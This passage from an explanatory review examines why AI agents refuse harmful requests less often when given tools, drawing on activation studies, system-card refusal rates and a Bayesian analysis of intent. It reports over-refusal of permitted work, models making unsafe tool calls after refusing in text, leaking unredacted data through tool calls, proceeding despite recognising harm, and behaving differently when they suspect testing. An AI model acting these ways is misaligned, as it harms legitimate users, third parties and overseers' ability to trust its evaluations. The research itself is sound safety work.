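
These rates also imply that Qwen's refusals in chat were a poor guide to its actions with tools. It made an unsafe call on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and on about 62% of the others. For Llama, the figures are 23% and about 48%. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It may look safest only because it uses tools less often in general, since it used them on just 40% of the benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

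A weakness of this design is that some of the divergence may come from phrasing, since the chat prompts never mention tools and the agent prompts ask for particular ones by name.

Rodríguez and colleagues addressed this by adding one change at a time. They ran harmful requests from AgentHarm, with the original wording, on eight open-weight models under five conditions. The first was an ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt that described the model as an autonomous assistant and urged it to act through tools, but supplied no tools. The next two showed the model the tools but told it to answer in ordinary prose, one without the urging in the system prompt and one with it. The last told the model to use the tools. The table gives refusal rates for three of the models and the average of all eight.

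| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| Agent-style system prompt, no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Tools visible, told to answer in prose | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% | 76.5% |
| The same, with the urging to use tools | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% | 68.9% |
| Told to use the tools | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% | 53.0% |

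Without tools, the agent-style system prompt did not lower refusal. Making tools visible lowered average refusal by 16 points, even though the models were instructed not to use them, and ordering the models to act lowered it by another 16. Refusal fell in every model from the first condition to the last, by between 15.5 and 84.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B would have seemed equally safe if tested only as chatbots, because their refusal rates in chat were less than one point apart, but the gap was 68 points when they were told to act.

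This contradicts Kumar and colleagues' 2024 finding that dummy tools alone made little difference. The 2024 test used large commercial models. The 2026 test by Rodríguez and colleagues used open-weight models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and it supplied the exact functions that each harmful task needed. Either difference might explain the conflict, but no experiment has settled it.

The chat baseline in this study also overstates the models' judgement. AgentHarm's requests ask the model to do things, and a chatbot without tools may reply that it can't. The researchers didn't count a reply as a refusal if it cited only a lack of tools, but the models still refused between 23% and 61% of the benign requests in chat. So some of the refusals in chat come from a more general reluctance, and some of the fall in refusals probably comes from that reluctance disappearing once the model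 has tools. Even so, the models complied with nearly half of the harmful requests when told to use the tools.

### What happens inside the model

To find where the refusal gets lost, researchers examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes text. They read them just before the model produces its first token, when it could still either refuse or act. A refusal direction is a pattern in these numbers that goes along with refusing. *Behavior Beyond Text* finds one by averaging the activations for harmful chat prompts, averaging them for benign chat prompts and subtracting:

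r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

Here μ is an average, and dividing by the length of the difference makes r one unit long. For a new prompt with activations x, the strength of the refusal signal is x · r, which is how far x extends along r. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for benign ones. The difference is (4, 0), so r is (1, 0). A new prompt with activations (4, 7) gets a signal of 4, close to the harmful average of 5. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

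A direction found this way might reflect the subject of a request rather than the model's tendency to refuse it. To check, the researchers compared harmful prompts that a model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. In all five models, the resulting direction was similar to the first one, with cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.86, where 1 means identical.

Rodríguez and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to test whether a model still distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones when it has tools. They found a direction from chat prompts and used it to score prompts with tools. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 81% to 95% for chat prompts. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the distinction remains with tools, though it is slightly weaker.

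The models' behaviour supports this. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, seven open-weight models received a web address and a tool for fetching the page. They fetched it in 95% to 100% of cases when the user wanted a summary. All seven fetched it less often when the user wanted to use the same page for something harmful, at rates from 8% to 90% depending on the model.

If the information is still there, something must change in how the model turns it into a refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the chance of refusal against the harm score and marked the score at which a model refuses half the time. This threshold was higher with tools in all eight models. Most of the models refused nearly every harmful request in chat, however mild it looked, but with tools they tended to refuse only requests above a fairly sharp cutoff in harm score. The gap in refusal rates was widest, at 43 to 98 percentage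 points, for the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, and smaller for the requests that looked worst.

The experiment covered only harmful requests, but the request to scan a codebase for security flaws would presumably score low even when it comes from an intruder. If the pattern holds, tools weaken refusal most when a request's wording shows the least sign of harm.

*Behavior Beyond Text* reports that the refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, all but Llama. Rodríguez and colleagues saw lower harm scores with tools, but the shift was no larger than the shifts along randomly chosen directions. They concluded that tools change the activations in general and don't specifically suppress the perception of harm. The weaker refusal signal may be part of the same general shift.

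In all five models of *Behavior Beyond Text*, prompts that led to unsafe calls tended to have a weaker refusal signal than prompts that didn't. To test whether the weak signal was the cause, the researchers set it back to its strength for the matching chat prompt while a model processed a harmful prompt with tools. If the weak signal fully explained the unsafe calls, they should have disappeared.

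The intervention prevented only 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's and 34% of Command R's. It prevented 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few to begin with. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. So the signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than what it does when it acts. Strengthening the signal further in Mistral and Llama removed nearly all unsafe calls, but it also removed 87% to 90% of the benign ones.

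A single direction may be too simple to represent refusal, and other layers or positions in the text may also matter. For now, developers could use the refusal signal to detect risky tool calls, but strengthening it is a poor way to prevent them.

### Training data, pressure and format

None of this shows why the threshold is higher with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the difference comes from pretraining, safety training, training in tool use or some combination.

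The most common explanation is that refusal training consists of text. Kumar and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2024, arguing that developers train models to refuse short requests in conversation and that agent tasks look too different for those refusals to carry over. If taken strictly, this explanation predicts that more training on written refusals would not reduce harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* tested that prediction by training seven models on 80 harmful requests answered with plain refusals and 80 benign requests answered normally, with no tool calls in the training data.

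In three of the models, the rate of harmful calls fell: from about 90% to 28% in Mistral-Nemo-12B, from 85% to 30% in Hermes-3 and from 70% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of benign requests. Of the other four, Llama-3.2-3B lost some of its benign tool use, two stopped using the tool for benign requests, and one produced garbled calls. The researchers trained each model only once, and the tool did nothing riskier than fetch a page. Still, the three successes rule out the strict version of the explanation, because they show that written refusals can affect tool calls, though not reliably.

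Another explanation is pressure to complete the task. An agent has a job, tools for doing it and often a system prompt urging it to finish. In the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, models refused far less often when ordered to use the tools than when they could only see them. *Mind the GAP* found that encouragement to call tools led five of six models to make forbidden calls more often. But the urging had almost no effect on Rodríguez's models without tools, so the wording can't be the whole cause.

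*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training models on agent tasks can also make them less likely to refuse harmful ones, even when the training tasks look harmless. A model that has completed thousands of tasks in training, and rarely had reason to decline one, may learn to complete whatever it receives. This would fit the finding that visible tools are enough to weaken refusal, since tools would usually have appeared in training alongside tasks to complete. No experiment has directly tested whether training causes this effect of visible tools.

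A third possible explanation is the output format, since a model may learn to refuse in words without learning to withhold a structured tool call. The best evidence for this is the agents that decline in writing but make the call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira found a case in which GPT-5.2 redacted personal data in its written answer but included the same data unredacted in its tool calls.

Tools also weaken refusals when the model's answer is only text, so format can't explain everything either. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models harmful questions about images, such as how to pick the pocket of the person shown. The tools only helped a model inspect the image, for example by zooming in or reading text, so any harm lay in the written answer. All 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, refused less often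 with tools, by between 2.3 and 12.6 percentage points.

The tool's output had little effect on the failure rate, which was 34.0% with the real zoom tool and 34.2% when Takehi and colleagues replaced it with a fake one that returned the original image. The effect of tools was also about the same with shorter, plainer instructions. Failures did become more common as the number of tool calls grew, perhaps because a longer context obscures the original request. When models with tools refused, they usually described the image first, whereas models without tools usually began with the refusal.

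The increases in this experiment are much smaller than most of the falls that Rodríguez and colleagues measured. The models and requests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the contrast suggests that working with tools weakens refusal somewhat even when the model can't carry out the harmful act, and more when it can. All three explanations are probably partly right. Text-based training seems the most basic, because task pressure and an unfamiliar format would weaken refusal less in a model that had practised refusing while using tools.

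### How far the results reach

The most detailed measurements come from open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, because researchers can't read the activations of commercial models. *Mind the GAP* and the image experiment show that commercial models have the same problem, but they don't show that it has the same internal cause.

Most of these experiments also tested models without reasoning. Rodríguez and colleagues switched it off where they could, and *Behavior Beyond Text* did the same. That removes the step in which a model trained by deliberative alignment would recall its safety policy. Cartagena and Teixeira let models reason, with mixed results. In 222 of 254 unsafe runs, by a rough keyword count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. In a separate run, where outside controls blocked the forbidden calls, it reasoned that the tools'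 own access controls could decide whether the user had permission.

The tools in nearly all of these tests were simulated. Rodríguez and colleagues told their models that the tools carried out real actions, but nobody knows how far the models' behaviour depended on believing this. Their main test also stopped after a single exchange. When they let the agents work through whole tasks, refusal rates differed from those in the short test by about 6 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, refusing 7.5% of requests in the short test but ending 31.6% of the longer runs with a refusal.

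## How often current coding agents refuse malicious and permitted tasks

Most of the experiments above used open-weight models. Anthropic publishes refusal rates for its commercial models in system cards, the capability and safety reports it releases with each model. The Mythos 5.1 figures given earlier come from one of its tests, which measures how often a coding agent complies with malicious requests and how often it refuses permitted ones.

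### The Claude Code test

Anthropic tests its models in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, which can read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Each model gets Claude Code's usual tools and system prompt, then 122 prompts related to cybersecurity. Of these, 61 violate Anthropic's usage policy, such as requests for malware, for code to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, or for software that monitors someone without their consent. The other 61 are requests for sensitive but permitted work, such as running tools that map a network, testing websites for vulnerabilities or analysing the output of a penetration test. Each model gets every prompt ten times, for a total of 610 runs for each set of 61.

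The tests left out the production safeguards, so the results mainly measure refusal learned in training, though the system prompt may also have some effect. In Anthropic's conversation tests about disordered eating, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 95.7% of risky requests without a system prompt and to 99.4% with the one from Anthropic's chat site. A company that builds a coding agent on a Claude model with its own system prompt could therefore see different rates from those in the card.

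These are the results from September 2026, with the percentages also converted into numbers of runs:

| Model | Refused malicious tasks | Helped with permitted tasks | Malicious runs not refused (of 610) | Permitted runs without help (of 610) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 59 | 10 |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 100 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 57 | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 57 | 6 |

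All four models made far more errors on malicious tasks than on permitted ones. Opus 5 failed to refuse about one in six malicious runs, and the two best models failed to refuse about one in eleven. None refused more than 3.1% of permitted runs. These agents refused far more often than the open-weight models that were told to use their tools, though the requests were different.

### Changes from one release to the next

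Opus 5 helped in 17 more permitted runs than Sonnet 5 but failed to refuse 43 more malicious ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful those 43 runs are and how common malicious requests are in real use, where they surely make up much less than half of requests. The tradeoff isn't always necessary, since Mythos 5 refused malicious tasks exactly as often as Sonnet 5 and helped with more of the permitted ones.

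When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it reported that the model refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests it should have accepted. By contrast, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, released on September 22, helped with permitted security tasks most often of the models tested and refused malicious ones least often.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model from October, refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with more of the permitted tasks. Training that only makes a model more or less reluctant will reduce one error and increase the other. A model can improve on both if it gets better at telling malicious requests from permitted ones, and Haiku 4.5 had plenty of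 room for that. The changes in Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 look more like changes in reluctance, although a model can change in both ways at once.

The system cards don't show how often the finished product refuses users' requests, because classifiers also block some of them. In November, Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before. That figure most likely describes the safeguards around the model, and the number of requests they block could fall by half without any change in what the model itself refuses.

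### Agents that operate a computer

A second test covers agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface or by entering commands. Anthropic gives them 112 harmful tasks in an isolated environment. The tasks involve surveillance and unauthorised data collection, producing and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse.

Opus 5 refused 93.75% of these tasks, the highest rate, although it had refused the fewest malicious requests as a coding agent. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 both refused 85.71%, and Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%. In a separate automated audit of the models' behaviour, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was therefore more careful than Opus 5 in one test and less careful in the other two, which makes it hard to rank the models by a single refusal rate.

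The subject matter may explain part of this, because a model can refuse requests about one subject more often than another. All of the coding prompts are about cybersecurity, while many of the computer tasks are about surveillance or abusive content. The conditions also differed slightly between models. Anthropic averaged runs with and without reasoning for Opus and Sonnet, but ran the Mythos models only with reasoning.

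The computer-use test also has no permitted tasks, so Opus 5's 93.75% could mean either that it recognises harmful tasks better than the other models or that it is more likely to refuse any computer-use task that looks sensitive. Its near-perfect record on permitted coding tasks makes the first explanation more plausible, but coding is a different setting.

Opus 5.5 seems to have lost much of this advantage. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of malicious computer-use tasks, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5, and that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both refused fewer than Haiku 5.5. If Anthropic used the same tasks for both Opus models, Opus 5.5's refusal rate was at least 11 percentage points lower than Opus 5's.

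Claude models do better in conversation. With a nearly final version of the chat site's system prompt, Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless ones. The gap of more than 15 points doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the conversation tests cover other subjects, such as weapons and extremism, and a response can be harmless without being a refusal. But the gap is consistent with tests on matched requests, which found that models refuse less often when they can act.

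### Refusal rates and capabilities

More capable models have not consistently been better at refusing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's safety scores in coding and computer use were between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation Anthropic reported, but it refused the fewest malicious requests.

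A refusal rate counts every failure to refuse equally, but a more capable agent can do more damage when it complies. In a test of multi-stage cyber operations, run without cybersecurity safeguards, an early version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges. Pogorelec reports 46.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 67.6% for Opus 5.5. A malicious request that gets past Haiku's training will therefore often end in a failed attempt, while one that gets past Opus 5.5's training is much more likely to succeed unless a classifier blocks it.

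The risk from malicious tasks can grow even if the refusal rate stays constant. Anthropic also tests how well its models can run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media over several weeks, while the simulation bans accounts and limits how often they can post. To measure capability alone, it uses versions of the models with reduced harmlessness training. In a scenario about discouraging a candidate's supporters from voting, the median score rose from 24 out of 32 for Mythos 5 to 29.5 for Mythos 5.1. The ordinary versions of the two models refused the same share of malicious computer-use tasks. The people targeted by the campaign were also simulated, so the scores may not carry over to real voters, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. But if Mythos 5.1 really is better at such campaigns, it could do more harm each time it fails to refuse one.

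### How precise the percentages are

Running each prompt ten times gives a good estimate of how a model treats these particular prompts. It says less about how the model would treat other malicious requests, because there are still only 61 of them. The usual 95% margin of error for a refusal rate p is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of independent trials. If all 610 runs were independent, the margin for Mythos 5.1's 90.3% would be about 2.3 percentage points. If the model instead treated each prompt the same way every time, the repetitions would add nothing, n would be 61 and the margin would be about 7.4 points. The truth is somewhere in between.

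The 7.1-point difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 could therefore be real, or it could shrink considerably with another set of prompts. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these margins suggest, because every model received the same prompts. The difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is two malicious runs and four permitted ones, which is too small to draw conclusions from, and Anthropic calls their refusal rates comparable. Anthropic also updates its evaluations between releases, so the same model can have different scores in different cards, and comparisons are safest within one card.

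An average refusal rate can also come about in very different ways. Opus 5 might refuse 51 of the malicious prompts every time and accept the other ten every time. Or it might accept each of the 61 prompts about one time in six. In the first case, most malicious users would get nowhere however often they asked. In the second, any of them could simply ask again, and the chance of at least one acceptance in ten tries would be

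1 − 0.836¹⁰ ≈ 83%

The same calculation gives 64% for Mythos 5.1. These are upper-end estimates, because models probably refuse some prompts every time and others only sometimes, and a developer who monitors accounts might notice the repeated attempts. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing the results for each prompt, or even just the share of prompts that a model accepted at least once.

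### Which requests the test leaves out

Anthropic wrote the usage policy, chose the prompts and ran the test. An outside group might have drawn the line between malicious and permitted requests elsewhere, or chosen harder cases near it. The card's tables compare Claude models only with each other. Comparing them with other developers' models requires a shared test such as AgentHarm, on which Yildirim found large differences.

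Each coding prompt is also a single request. Users can push back after a refusal, and Anthropic's conversation tests on election integrity suggest that this matters. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.7% of single harmful requests but appropriately in only 90% (±5 points) of longer conversations. In one, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model declined each time, so someone counting refusals could have marked the conversation as a success, even though the refusals described how to put such a list together.

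The same problem could affect the coding results. Agents sometimes refuse in writing and make the harmful tool call anyway, and Anthropic's description of the Claude Code test doesn't specify whether such a run counts as a refusal.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, an investigator examines a model's internal activity, and a judge model scores how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. Scores were at least 6 out of 10, the level at which the awareness is linked to a specific choice, in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

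The audit is separate from the Claude Code test, so these percentages don't apply to that test. But a model could easily treat a bare request for malware as a test. It might then refuse more readily than it would for a real user, or comply because the request appears to have no real consequences.

The most important limitation is how Anthropic sorts the prompts. Requests for malware or covert monitoring software are mostly recognisable as malicious from their wording, so a model can do well on that half without working out who is asking. Helping is always the right answer on the permitted half, which includes testing a website for vulnerabilities, although an attacker may well begin the same way.

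The codebase scan would presumably also belong in the permitted half, since Anthropic lets every user of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. An agent would then get credit for running the scan whether the owner or the intruder asked for it. A model could score 100% on both halves and still help every intruder who asked for something on the permitted list.

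## Why a request does not reveal its purpose

The codebase scan is hard to judge because an agent can base a refusal only on what it has received. Let x stand for all of that: the user's message, the system prompt, the files and the results of earlier tool calls. If the owner and the intruder produce the same x, then

P(refuse | x, owner) = P(refuse | x, intruder)

Linder and colleagues conclude that a user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone. They also use the example of a private codebase scan.

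Wording still carries information about intent whenever attackers and legitimate users tend to write differently. Someone who asks for working ransomware, for example, reveals a lot about their purpose. But attackers choose their own words, and the better they imitate legitimate users, the less an agent can learn from the text. It then has to rely on the base rate, which is the share of malicious requests among all requests of that kind, or on facts from outside the conversation.

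### What a refusal says about the user

Bayes' rule shows how the base rate and the wording combine. In its odds form, it is

P(malicious | x) / P(legitimate | x) = [P(malicious) / P(legitimate)] × [P(x | malicious) / P(x | legitimate)]

The left side is the odds that a request is malicious, given that the agent has read it. The first factor on the right is the base rate, written as odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often malicious and legitimate users send the exact request x. If both groups send it equally often, the ratio is 1, and reading the request does not change the odds.

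In an example with invented numbers, 100 out of 100,000 security requests are malicious, so the odds that a request is malicious start at 1 to 999. The agent refuses 90% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones, close to Mythos 5.1's rates in the Claude Code test.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Carried out | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
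| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 refusals, about 4%, went to attackers. Bayes' rule gives the same result. A malicious request is 45 times as likely to be refused as a legitimate one (90% divided by 2%), so a refusal raises the odds that a request is malicious from 1:999 to 45:999.

The 90% chance that the agent refuses an attacker is easy to confuse with the 4% chance that a refused user is an attacker. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and legitimate prompts, like Anthropic's, about 98% of the same agent's refusals would be correct, because the base rate of malicious prompts is much higher in the test than in actual use.

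If the agent refused all 100 attackers, the 4% would rise only to 4.8%. Halving the wrongful refusals would raise it to 8.3%, because legitimate users vastly outnumber attackers.

A developer would struggle to measure the real base rate of malicious requests because it can count only the ones it recognises. An intruder who sends a plausible request is counted as a legitimate user. Linder and colleagues had security experts estimate how often legitimate users send various requests, but they consider these estimates highly subjective and recommend using collected data instead. They also suggest that future work estimate how often illegitimate users send the same requests, since the ratio between the two frequencies may matter more.

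A request's rarity among legitimate users is only a weak sign of malice, and Bayes' rule shows why. Administrators rarely ask to install a certificate that lets a company inspect its own encrypted traffic, since they might do it only at setup and at each renewal. The request is suspicious only if the average attacker makes it more often than the average administrator.

### When refusing is still right

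If 96% of refusals hit legitimate users, the agent may seem far too cautious. But whether it is depends on what each error costs. Let B be the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate user, H the harm prevented by refusing an attacker, and p the probability that this request is malicious. Refusing prevents an expected harm of p × H and costs an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B. It is the better choice when

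p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H)

Suppose helping one attacker does fifty times as much harm (H) as refusing one legitimate user (B). The threshold for refusal is then a 1/51, or about 2%, chance that the request comes from an attacker, so the agent should refuse even a request that is 98% likely to be legitimate.

| Harm prevented (H) | Refuse if the chance of malice exceeds |
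|---|---|
| a quarter of B | 80% |
| equal to B | 50% |
| 50 times B | 2% |
| 999 times B | 1 in 1,000 |
| 999,999 times B | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Suppose intruders and owners are equally likely to use the plain wording of the codebase scan request. The chance of malice then stays at 1 in 1,000, well below the 2% threshold, so the agent should run the scan for everyone. Doing so will sometimes help an intruder, but it is still the right decision under these assumptions. Refusing would be right only if H were more than 999 times B.

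By the same threshold, the agent in the example does more good than harm. Its refusals prevent 90 × 50 = 4,500 units of harm and forgo 1,998 units of benefit, where one unit equals B. But the overall result can be positive even if many individual refusals aren't worth making.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, helps separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. It models the agent as giving every request a suspicion score and refusing those above a cutoff. Discriminability is how far apart the scores of malicious and legitimate requests lie, and the response criterion is where the cutoff sits. In the standard version, both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

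If the example agent fits this model, lowering the cutoff until it refuses 95 attackers instead of 90 would raise the number of refused legitimate users from 1,998 to about 4,500. That is not worth it, even when each attacker counts fifty times as much as a legitimate user. With the same weighting, the best cutoff is higher than the agent's present one. The agent would then refuse only about 78 attackers, but also only about 515 legitimate users, and the net gain would rise from roughly 2,500 units to 3,400. So an agent that refuses fewer malicious requests can be the better agent, even with attackers weighted this heavily.

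Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how readily 13 models refused requests and how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. They kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, for example by stressing direct answers, refusal or clarification. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. Their ability to tell the requests apart changed much less, and not in a consistent direction. More specific prompts, including some that set a default for uncertain cases, also made the models refuse more without reliably improving that ability.

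The experiment tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and nobody has repeated it with agents. Still, the result fits the argument here. A developer can easily move the cutoff with an instruction, and Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest setting it by weighing the harm from each of the two errors. But an instruction to be careful gives the model no new information about the user.

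### Harm that would happen anyway

H is the harm that a refusal prevents, which can be much smaller than the harm an attacker does. If a successful attack does damage D, then

H = D × (chance of success with the agent's help − chance of success without it)

Suppose D is 500 times B, and the intruder would succeed 30% of the time with the agent and 20% without it. Then H is 50 times B, and the threshold is 2%, as before. If the intruder could instead use another tool with a 29% chance of success, H falls to 5 times B and the threshold rises to about 17%. A successful attack does the same damage in both cases, but refusing now lowers its chance of success by only 1 percentage point instead of 10.

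Anthropic already sets a model's safeguards according to how much more it could help attackers than other widely used models and tools do. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, these safeguards block exploit development by default but not the search for vulnerabilities. Irregular applies the same idea to knowledge, arguing that techniques up to undergraduate level add little risk because people can easily find them elsewhere. It also suggests that a model might refuse to write an exploit for a newly published flaw but write one for an old flaw that most systems have patched.

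Other safeguards reduce H too. If a classifier would block the intruder anyway, the model's refusal prevents little extra harm. Askell and colleagues tell Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse and needn't act as the last line of defence. This is reasonable for a model backed by good classifiers, but risky as a general rule. If designers make each layer lenient because they rely on the others, an attacker may get through all of them.

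The argument from availability has a weakness, because legitimate users can also go elsewhere. B is also the difference between what the owner achieves with the agent and without it. If another tool would serve the owner and the intruder equally well, B and H shrink together and the threshold stays the same. The threshold rises only if attackers find substitutes more easily, which seems likely for skilled attackers, who can build or adapt their own tools. According to Linder and colleagues, much of the risk comes from a small number of such attackers, and a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. The attackers with the largest D may therefore be the ones a refusal hinders least. A beginner does less damage but may depend completely on the agent.

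The fact that information is freely available is a stronger reason for a chatbot to answer a question than for an agent to carry out a task, because the agent also does the work.

### Asking the user

An agent that doesn't know why someone wants a scan could simply ask. Bayes' rule treats the answer like any other evidence and multiplies the odds by

P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | legitimate)

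Suppose the agent asks whose code it is, and 95% of legitimate users say it belongs to their company. So do 90% of attackers, since they lose nothing by lying. The odds of malice fall from 1:999 to about 1:1,055, too small a change to affect any sensible decision. Such an answer helps only if attackers and legitimate users answer differently, and an attacker who knows which answer works has every reason to give it.

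A question that catches many attackers in its first week may catch almost none a year later. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi discusses users who say they are nurses to get information about overdoses. He argues that as word spreads about which claims work, a model can rely only on signals that are hard to fake, and that a good decision rule has to keep working even when users largely know what it is.

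An incriminating answer is far more informative than a reassuring one. If 5% of intruders admit that they have no right to the code, and only 0.1% of legitimate users give an answer like that by mistake, such an answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50 and raises its probability to about 5%. Askell and colleagues give a more blatant example: Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says they want to kill their sister with it. Claude may stay wary afterwards, even if the user claims to have been joking.

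Follow-up questions can also expose inconsistencies. An intruder who claims to work for the company may not know what the program does, or may give a company name that contradicts the copyright notices in the files. Keeping a false story consistent takes effort and knowledge, so these questions make lying harder. But honest users can look inconsistent too, since a contractor in the first week of a job may know as little about the code as an intruder.

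Clarifying questions work best when the user wants the agent to understand. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a database request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget," where the budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. A clarifying question would settle this. Saparina and Lapata instead train a model to list the possible interpretations with an answer to each, which saves the user a round of conversation. The owner's request to know which flaws "matter most" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean the flaws that are easiest to exploit or those that would expose the most data.

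Writing a separate answer for each possible purpose doesn't work when the purpose is hidden. If an agent wrote one answer for owners and another for intruders, an intruder would read the one for owners.

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) found that clarification can help honest users a lot. The study tested 14 models on 398 queries that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that it is for a marketing course. The researchers listed harmless information that would meet each user's need and measured how much of it the models provided.

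| What the user revealed | Share of the need met, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Only the query | 10.5% to 37.6% |
| The query and its purpose in one message | 25.1% to 72.1% |
| The purpose during a longer conversation | 37.0% to 75.2% |
| No purpose, only rephrasing, complaints or filler | 15.3% to 49.6% |

The models evidently had the information and withheld it because they misread the purpose. Explaining the purpose helped more than just persisting, but the most harmful response in a conversation also became worse. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 counts as harmful, Qwen3-Next-80B's average rose from 1.5 for the first response to 3.9 for the most harmful response in conversations with explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5's average rose from 1.5 to 2.1. Part of this increase comes from length, since a longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce something harmful. Qwen's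 average reached 3.3 even when the user explained nothing.

Zheng and colleagues made every user in the benchmark honest, so it can't be used to test whether explanations distinguish honest users from attackers. An attacker who typed the same sentence about a marketing course would get the same help, because the requests would be identical.

When Gupta and Tanwisuth used system prompts that told models to resolve ambiguity before answering, the models asked for clarification more often but did not get better at refusing the right requests. They asked in 47.4% of responses, compared with 32.3% under the other prompts. The researchers scored only one response to each request, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would have used the answers to their questions.

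Anthropic found that in cybersecurity conversations, Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the end goal sooner than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. For instance, it would ask what a requested program would be used for before starting work. Sonnet 4.6 more often helped step by step until something clearly harmful appeared. Anthropic bases this finding on experts' reading of transcripts and gives no figure for it.

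Asking the user about a request's purpose before the first tool call is useful even if the answer proves little, because the agent has done nothing yet that would need undoing. The answer is also a record that the developer can compare with what the user does later. Askell and colleagues argue that a user who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm. That matters for judging the model's conduct, though it doesn't make the victim safer.

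### One answer for everyone who might ask

A model can't tell apart the people who send the same message, so Askell and colleagues advise Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending it and choose the best response for the whole group, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices." For example, Claude should answer a question about which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and the few with bad intentions gain little from it.

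Askell and colleagues say that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. These proportions match the last two rows of the threshold table, where H is enormous. Askell and colleagues also say that Claude can carry out other tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm, which fits the threshold calculation if H is smaller than B.

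The constitution's guidance doesn't always match the calculation. Claude should be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere. One reason is that people with bad intentions are more likely to word the request this way, which fits Bayes' rule. The other reason, that giving such instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude, doesn't depend on H or B.

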